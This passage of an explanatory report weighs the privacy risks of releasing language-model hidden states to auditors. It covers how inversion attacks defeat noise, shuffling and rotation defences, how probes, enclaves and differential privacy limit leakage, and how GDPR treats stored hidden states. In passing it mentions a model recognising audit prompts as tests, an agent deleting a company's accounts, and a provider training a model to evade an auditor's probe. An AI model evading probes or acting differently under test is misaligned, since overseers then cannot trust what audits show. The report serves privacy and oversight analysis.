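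| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Standard deviation 0.01 | Almost as much as before | Below 0.4 |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 | Noise blocked the attack | Close to guessing |
| Laplace noise on the hidden states | ε = 5,000, numbers clipped at 200 | As much as before | Slightly lower |

The dropout result is less alarming than it looks, because reconstructed text can have a high similarity score without matching much of the original wording. In the same paper, other attacks with a similarity of around 70 had a token F1 of only about 30 to 45, and a method that matched no tokens still had a similarity of 44. Dropout at that level probably hides much of the wording, but it also leaves the model useless.

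The Laplace noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one input changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 2.7 when ε = 1, but it has more than 2,000 digits when ε = 5,000, so the guarantee offers no practical protection. The noise still stopped Dong and colleagues' own gradient method, which recovered nothing meaningful at any noise level they tried. A provider that had tested only that attack would have thought the defence worked.

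Small disturbances to hidden states do little to prevent reconstruction, partly because token-by-token search usually tolerates more error than it is guaranteed to. The search is guaranteed to find the right token if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. That limit covers the worst case, in which the error points straight towards the wrong token, and random noise in 4,096 dimensions hardly ever does.

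Suppose the right token's hidden state is at distance 1 from its nearest rival, and the provider adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the state's 4,096 numbers. The total error has a length of about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, nearly thirteen times the limit of 0.5 within which the right token is guaranteed to be closest. But the rival comes out closer only if the part of the noise pointing towards it exceeds 0.5. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1, so this happens about three times in ten million. Even if all 128,000 candidates were at distance 1, the chance that any of them came out closer than the right token would be below 4%.

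As noise increases, it first hides words whose hidden states are close to those of other tokens. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the noisy hidden state is closer to a wrong token at distance 1 than to the right one about 2% of the time. For a wrong token at distance 3, this happens about once in a billion times. If common words are as crowded together among hidden states as they are among embeddings, noise will hide "the" and "of" before it hides patients' names and diagnoses.

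Noise need not degrade users' answers in an audit, as it can in split inference. The MMLU score fell in Dong and colleagues' tests because the server had to continue the computation from the noisy hidden states. A provider being audited can compute answers from the clean hidden states and give the auditor a noisy copy. The noise would then affect only the auditor's accuracy, which these tests did not measure. A probe might still separate two widely spaced groups under noise that makes neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart. The provider should add the noise once and reuse that copy, because an auditor who receives 100 copies with independent noise can average them and reduce the noise tenfold.

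### Shuffling, splitting and disguising

Other defences keep the hidden-state values accurate but make them harder to interpret. *PermLLM* (2024) combines cryptography with random shuffling to speed up private inference, and demonstrates the method on a model with six billion parameters.

Token matching defeats such shuffling, and Thomas and colleagues report that it also works against added noise. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, which covers the attack in more detail, tested unshuffled hidden states first. The researchers recovered all 1,000 prompts exactly at every tested layer of Gemma-2-2B, and at least 99.7% of them at every tested layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts had at most 50 tokens, and recovering one of that length took about two minutes. The researchers accepted any candidate within a threshold tuned on 50 other prompts,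 rather than requiring an exact match. This allows for hardware that rounds differently and gives the attack some tolerance for deliberate noise.

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), a defence proposed by the same team, divides a prompt's tokens among several servers. A server that holds only every fourth position has to guess four tokens together to test its next hidden state, with up to 2.7 × 10²⁰ combinations. A language model could rule out most of these, and the protection fails if the servers pool their data. Thomas and colleagues describe Cascade as orders of magnitude faster than existing schemes. It is less useful for an audit, because an auditor who needs all the positions would pool the servers' data.

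*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026), a more recent proposal for private inference, cites both the token-matching attack and research on cracking substitution ciphers, which always replace a given symbol with the same code. Whatever disguise a provider uses, an auditor has the advantage of being able to submit known texts, which an ordinary eavesdropper may not be able to do.

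Suppose the provider multiplies every hidden state h by a secret rotation matrix Q and releases Qh. Distances stay the same, so a linear probe trained on the rotated hidden states works as well as one trained on the originals. But an auditor with the weights can submit a long document, compute its true hidden states, and compare them with the rotated ones. With about 4,096 suitable pairs, the auditor can solve for Q and undo the rotation for every user. An auditor without the weights could train an inverter directly on the rotated hidden states.

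### Changing what the auditor receives

Since disturbing the hidden states works poorly, a provider can instead limit whose text the auditor works with or what leaves the building.

The simplest arrangement uses only prompts that the auditor wrote or that users agreed to share. The auditor can then have the full record and run every test from the previous sections, including edits to the hidden states. No other user has to trust the auditor, and the extra work is mostly collecting prompts. But the auditor can't investigate a real incident like the deleted accounts unless the company consents, and invented prompts may miss rare problems. The model may also recognise an artificial prompt as a test, as the autoencoders' explanations often suggested it did.

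Auditors can get realistic prompts from users who consent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their evaluations with conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. These users may differ from those who don't agree, and their consent doesn't cover the people they write about. One mental-health prompt that Dong and colleagues reconstructed describes the writer's husband, ex-boyfriend, daughter and stepdaughter.

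The provider can instead run the auditor's probe itself and release only the scores. Dong and colleagues cite OpenAI's business privacy page for a similar practice, in which automated safety classifiers produce data about conversations without anyone examining the prompts directly. A linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per hidden state, while the eight-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion per token, so the probe adds almost no computation. With only the scores, the auditor can measure how often a known problem occurs but can't explore an unexpected result. The auditor also has to trust the provider to run the right probe on the right model and not leave out embarrassing conversations.

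A secure enclave lets auditors explore more freely. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware can also sign a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which lets both sides check what is running. The auditor's program examines the text and hidden states inside, and only approved results come out. Dong and colleagues recommend this kind of confidential computing as a measure providers can take immediately, and name AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 graphics chips that support it. Both sides must trust the chip makers and whoever approves the results. The enclave should contain the whole model, because if it holds only the first two layers and sends their hidden states outside, an attacker can recover more than half of short prompts exactly.

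Encrypted computation would reduce the need to trust hardware, but it is far slower. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* describes cryptographic inference as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and Dong and colleagues call the overhead of homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, unacceptable for deployment. If a model ordinarily processes a conversation in a tenth of a second, 10,000 conversations would take about 17 minutes, or almost 12 days at a thousand times slower. Many of these methods also replace parts of the model with approximations, so the auditor would be studying a slightly different computation.

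Auditing doesn't require encrypting the whole model, though, because the provider already has the users' text. The auditor does need to hide its probe from the provider if the provider might train the model to evade it. The slow parts of encrypted inference are the non-linear steps, and a linear probe uses only multiplication and addition. The provider could therefore compute the hidden states normally and apply an encrypted copy of the probe to them. The auditor would still have to trust the provider to use the real hidden states.

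Short retention is the least burdensome safeguard. If the provider deletes hidden states after a day, a thief who breaks in next month won't find today's. Deletion offers little protection against Dong and colleagues' auditor, who has already made a copy. Even without a copy, an auditor with a single machine could recover about 720 prompts of 50 tokens in 24 hours at Thomas and colleagues' speed. Deletion also limits investigations, because if the company notices its missing accounts after a week, the auditor has to regenerate the hidden states from the text log.

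### How much text a score reveals

Releasing scores instead of hidden states protects users only if the scores contain little information. A yes-or-no answer about a whole conversation carries at most one bit, while identifying a single token takes about 17 bits.

A score for every token can reveal far more. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits. If ordinary prose contains about three bits per token, these scores could be enough to reconstruct the text. An auditor with the weights and the probe would try each possible token, keep the candidates that produce the released score, and use a language model to choose among them. Most scores from a confident probe are close to 0 or 1, so they carry fewer than 6.7 bits each, but releasing scores from several probes adds information.

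Experiments on output probabilities show that this is a practical concern. An inverter recovered a quarter of short prompts exactly from Llama-2's outputs, which, before the softmax, are equivalent to the scores of 32,000 linear probes on one hidden state. An audit would normally release far fewer scores, so this result doesn't indicate how much a few probes would leak.

Sparse features probably offer little protection. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. If 50 out of 65,536 features are active for a token, there are about 2⁵⁸⁶ possible lists, even ignoring the features' strengths, so a list can carry up to 586 bits, over thirty times what is needed to identify the token. Real lists vary much less, but a provider should protect them as it would users' text until it has tried to reconstruct the text from them.

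### An audit of 10,000 medical conversations

Suppose a provider runs a medical chatbot on Llama-3.1-8B, and an auditor wants to know whether the model detects emergencies but fails to tell users to seek help. There are 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A full record of the hidden states at one layer would take 82 GB, which fits on a memory stick. At Thomas and colleagues' speed of about 2.4 seconds per token, a hundred machines could recover all the text from that record in about three days, assuming longer prompts don't slow the search.

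In the first arrangement, the provider runs a probe and releases only totals. The auditor trains the probe on invented conversations, half of them about emergencies, and sends it to the provider. The provider applies the probe at the end of each user's last message and checks whether the reply advised seeking urgent care. It then returns four totals, counting flagged and unflagged conversations with and without that advice. Together, these totals can convey at most about 37 bits, little more than two tokens' worth of information.

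A malicious auditor could still misuse the totals by submitting a probe that responds only to one patient's name. A count of one instead of zero would reveal that this person had used the service. Differential privacy works well here because adding or removing one conversation changes only one total, by one. Laplace noise with ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which barely affects a total of 80 but makes zero and one hard to tell apart. The provider also has to limit the number of questions, since the auditor could otherwise average out the noise by repeating one.

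The totals are safe to release but hard to interpret. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations are real emergencies and the probe classifies 95% of both emergencies and other conversations correctly. It then flags 190 emergencies and 490 other conversations. If 80 of these 680 conversations contained no advice to seek urgent care, the auditor can't tell from the totals how many were emergencies the model mishandled and how many were minor complaints, such as colds, that it answered correctly. The probe's error rates on invented conversations also may not hold for real ones.

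With a secure enclave, the auditor's program can examine those 80 conversations more closely. It first uses an ordinary language model to identify the real emergencies from the transcripts. It then generates autoencoder explanations at 20 positions in each conversation and checks whether they mention an emergency before the reply begins. At about 500 tokens per explanation, this takes 800,000 tokens, compared with 5 billion for explaining every position in all 10,000 conversations. If the explanations mention an emergency, the program can edit them and replay the conversations to test whether that information affects the advice.

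The explanations have to stay inside the enclave because they can quote the conversations word for word. The program could release only the number of real emergencies and the results of the replay. If the auditor doubts the language model's judgement, a doctor bound by medical confidentiality could read the 80 conversations on a screen inside the provider's building. This would expose 80 patients' conversations to one more person, while the other 9,920 would stay with the provider.

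## How data protection law treats stored hidden states

If the medical chatbot has users in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any personal data the provider keeps about them. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The GDPR does not regulate anonymous data, so if the stored hidden states were anonymous, the provider could keep them indefinitely and share them freely, even though it would have to justify keeping the same conversations as text.

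No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt are personal data, so the answer has to come from rules made for other kinds of data. The GDPR and the judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are binding. Data protection authorities also publish opinions and guidelines that indicate how they will enforce the law, but a court can disagree with them. Researchers' conclusions about hidden states have no legal force.

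### Does the information relate to someone who can be identified?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) divide the definition of personal data into two questions: whether the information relates to a natural person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If either answer is no, the information is anonymous. The guidelines are still a draft, open for comments until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

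Most prompts relate to a person. According to the draft, information relates to a person if, for example, it describes their characteristics or actions. "I'm a nurse" describes a characteristic of the user, and "Delete the old backups" records something the user asked an agent to do. Prompts can also relate to people who never used the system, such as the employees on a payroll.

Turning the prompt into numbers probably doesn't change this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection and only software can extract the information. A paper by the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg seems to be the closest a regulator has come to discussing hidden states. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing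 personal data in relation to AI*, the authority notes that the numbers an AI system uses to code and display data may identify a person.

Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. The EDPB's opinion lists factors to consider, including the cost and time needed to obtain any additional information and the technology available. To identify someone from hidden states, one usually has to recover the text and then work out whom it concerns. The words "Delete the old backups" alone don't reveal who typed them, but a long medical question might identify its writer by mentioning a job, a town and a rare illness. A provider that stores the hidden states under an account number can identify the user without recovering any text.

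### Trained weights are a separate question

Much of the legal debate about language models concerns their weights, which are the same for every user. Hidden states are numbers that the model computes anew from each prompt, so a legal decision about weights doesn't settle the status of hidden states.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concludes that a language model stores no personal data. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the commissioner argues that the model retains only patterns in how such fragments occur together. These patterns don't identify a particular Mia Müller the way a vehicle identification number identifies a car and, indirectly, its owner.

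Attackers have extracted training data from models, but the commissioner doubts that this proves the weights contain personal data. The commissioner reads the case law to mean that a method of identifying someone counts towards making data personal only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate time, cost or labour. Extraction takes expertise, and an attacker needs the original training data to confirm the result.

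The EDPB took a different view of weights in Opinion 28/2024. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that authorities must judge each model individually. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about anyone in its training set is insignificant, whether by examining the model directly or by querying it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) cites this position in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

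Neither the Hamburg paper nor the opinion settles the status of hidden states. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, though it also states that the GDPR applies to personal data collected while a model is in use, even if the model itself is anonymous. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the Hamburg analysis concerns training data in the weights, not what a model computes from a user's prompt. They think stored hidden states should carry the same duties as the prompts, which is their own inference from the injectivity theorem and their recovery experiments.

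Some of the Hamburg commissioner's reasoning supports that inference. In a footnote, the paper rejects a comparison between language models and encryption because the right key can restore an encrypted text completely, while no key restores a model's training data. The weights do work as such a key for a full record of hidden states. The practical obstacles are also smaller than for training data, because recovering a short prompt can take only minutes and replay can confirm it without the original text. The commissioner already accepts that people can demand access to an AI system's input or demand its erasure. It would be odd if a provider could avoid those demands by storing the same input in another form.

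### The same record in different hands

Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In the leading case, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español after the bank failed in 2017. The SRB invited them to comment and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, an auditing and advisory company, in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

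The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling in EDPS v SRB. The court ruled that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for a recipient, because some recipients can't identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte, which received them, could do so.

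The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB's draft guidelines apply the ruling's reasoning to the GDPR. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte had held the key to the codes or could have identified the writers by cross-checking other information.

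A provider has the model's weights and usually its users' account details, so it can recover the text from stored hidden states and link it to a person. The hidden states are therefore very likely personal data for the provider, even after it deletes the text. Hidden states from an isolated prompt that identifies nobody, stored without an account number, could be an exception.

Whether stored hidden states are personal data for an outside auditor depends first on who controls the work. Under the draft guidelines, an auditor who processes hidden states on the provider's behalf must treat them as personal if they are personal for the provider. The EDPB's example is an agency that analyses customer records for a shop. If the recipient is independent, the answer depends on the recipient's own means of identifying people. The example here is a research institute that receives patient records from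 a hospital and decides for itself how to use them.

Applied to hidden states from users' conversations, these rules suggest the following answers. None of them comes from a court decision about hidden states.

| Holder | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider with the weights and account details | Personal data | The provider can recover the text and identify the user |
| Auditor working on the provider's behalf, with or without the weights | Personal data | The EDPB's draft applies the provider's perspective |
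| Independent auditor with the weights | Personal data if the text or other information identifies people | The auditor can recover the text |
| Independent auditor without the weights who can obtain hidden states for chosen texts | Probably the same | The auditor can train an inverter or test candidate texts |
| Independent auditor with only hidden states from an unreleased model and no account details | Possibly anonymous | The auditor may have no realistic way to recover the text |

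An auditor in the last row can do little, because even training a probe requires hidden states whose input texts the auditor knows. The access that makes hidden states useful for an audit therefore also tends to make them personal data.

That status can also change if the developer later releases the weights, because an auditor who kept the record can then recover the text. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, and it warns in its draft that identification is generally more likely to succeed with detailed data that contain many values per record. A full record of hidden states contains thousands of numbers for every token.

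### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission has proposed adding this dependence on the holder to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation.

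An independent laboratory might plan to send hidden states it cannot invert to another laboratory that has the model's weights. Under the Commission's wording, the planned transfer alone would not make the hidden states personal data for the sender. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data further than the Court of Justice had. They cited the court's statement that impersonal data may become personal when somebody makes them available to a recipient who can identify the people concerned.

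Member states deleted the new definition from their first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents national governments, agreed a negotiating position that also keeps the current definition. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would instead add an Article 25a to clarify when pseudonymised data are personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on criticism from the privacy group noyb, says the Council's text would narrow the GDPR's scope and regularly exclude user IDs and similar pseudonyms.

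The existing definition still applies. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a 24 November update from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. In August, a summary of an article by Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, reported more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and predicted that the talks would continue into 2027.

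### Deleting a conversation

Suppose the nurse deletes her conversation and asks the provider to erase her data under Article 17 of the GDPR. The provider deletes the text, but its monitoring system still stores the hidden states. If these are personal data for the provider, her request covers them too. If the provider deleted only the text, it could still reconstruct everything she wrote from the hidden states.

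Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin also describes a similar problem in a pending case about a church register. After leaving the Catholic Church, a man wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese only put a line through his details, which stayed legible, and Belgium's data protection authority ordered it to erase them. In October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, said he may seek erasure unless the Church has compelling grounds to keep the details. If the national court requires erasure, the Church must obscure the identifying details, but it may keep the date and place of baptism if these no longer identify him.

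Medina's opinion does not bind the court, and hidden states are harder to read than a crossed-out name. But the comparison is reasonable, because the provider has the weights needed to read them. By the same logic, a provider could keep a count of the emergencies a probe detected, as long as the count did not identify anyone.

Short-lived caches should cause fewer problems. The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay and normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request. A cache that expires within a day will usually be gone by then, while hidden states in monitoring archives and research datasets may remain for years. The provider must also tell anyone it gave the data to, such as an outside auditor, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

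To erase a single message, the provider would also have to delete or recompute the hidden states that follow it. If the provider has also trained a model on the conversation, erasure from the weights is a separate question. The Hamburg commissioner says there is no right to erase data from the model, whereas under the EDPB's approach, whether the model contains personal data depends on the case.

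### Answering an access request

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and obtain a copy. If the provider still has the input text, supplying it gives the user the content of the hidden states in readable form. Sending the hidden states as well would add little, and the GDPR requires the provider to communicate intelligibly. The provider should still disclose that it keeps hidden states and for how long, because Article 15 also covers the categories of data and their storage period.

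Access requests are harder to handle when a provider has deleted the text and kept the hidden states. The provider could run a recovery program, which might take minutes for a short prompt or days for a long session, but the GDPR does not specifically address whether it must. Recovery would put private text back into readable form, possibly including information about other people. But if providers never had to recover the text, they could avoid answering access requests meaningfully by keeping conversations only as hidden states, which seems hard to reconcile with the purpose of the right of access.

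The Council's proposed rules on excessive requests would not solve this problem. Lewis Silkin gives the example of somebody who submits many similar requests solely to harm the organisation. A single request from a user who wants to see an old conversation differs in both number and purpose.

Saved results from probes and verbalizers need separate treatment because they can add new statements about a person, which may be false. If the provider saves a verbalizer's statement that a user's first language is Russian, the user could ask to see it and have it corrected. It is less clear that the provider would have to run a verbalizer on hidden states it had never examined, since a right to the data it holds may not include a right to every conclusion it could draw from them.

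### Sharing records with an outside auditor

Under EDPS v SRB, a provider that plans to share users' data with an auditor must tell users about the auditor if the provider itself can identify them when it collects the data. Removing account numbers after an incident would not make up for failing to inform users at the start.

The provider also needs a legal basis for sharing the data. One possibility is legitimate interest, for which Opinion 28/2024 sets out a three-step test. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives improving threat detection as an example. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the provider's interest.

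In the medical audit, the necessity step would favour releasing four totals rather than a full record if the totals answer the auditor's question. If they don't, the provider has a stronger case for letting the auditor examine selected conversations under tighter controls. *National Law Review* argues that data the recipient can't realistically link to a person should also weigh in favour of disclosure. For health data, legitimate interest is not enough, because one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR must also apply, such as the patient's explicit consent.

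An auditor who acts only on the provider's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, which requires a contract limiting what the auditor may do with the data. This arrangement protects users, but it lets the provider decide what the auditor examines. An auditor who independently chooses the questions and conversations would probably be a controller, which needs its own legal basis for processing the data and has its own duties to users. The provider and the auditor need to decide between these arrangements before the provider shares any records.

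### Keeping data for safety

A provider may have good reasons to keep a conversation that a user has asked it to delete. The session in which the agent deleted the company's accounts, for example, might be evidence in a lawsuit. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep.

Once the EU AI Act's logging duties begin, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not specifically require these logs to include hidden states, so it gives providers little reason to store them if text and a list of the agent's actions are enough to comply.

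Without a legal obligation, a provider would often rely on legitimate interest. The Council's negotiating position, which is not in force, would add an Article 88bis explicitly recognising this basis for developing and operating AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI*, an Italian news report, the text specifies that developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data. In noyb's reading, the provision would make AI-related processing generally lawful.

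The necessity step is particularly hard to pass for hidden states, because a provider that keeps the text and the weights can usually recompute them. Storing them as well creates a second copy of the conversation, which adds privacy risk but little evidence. The provider has a better argument for storing them when recomputation would lose something relevant, as it could in a mixture-of-experts model whose routing depended on other users' requests. Even then, the argument supports keeping hidden states only from the sessions under investigation.
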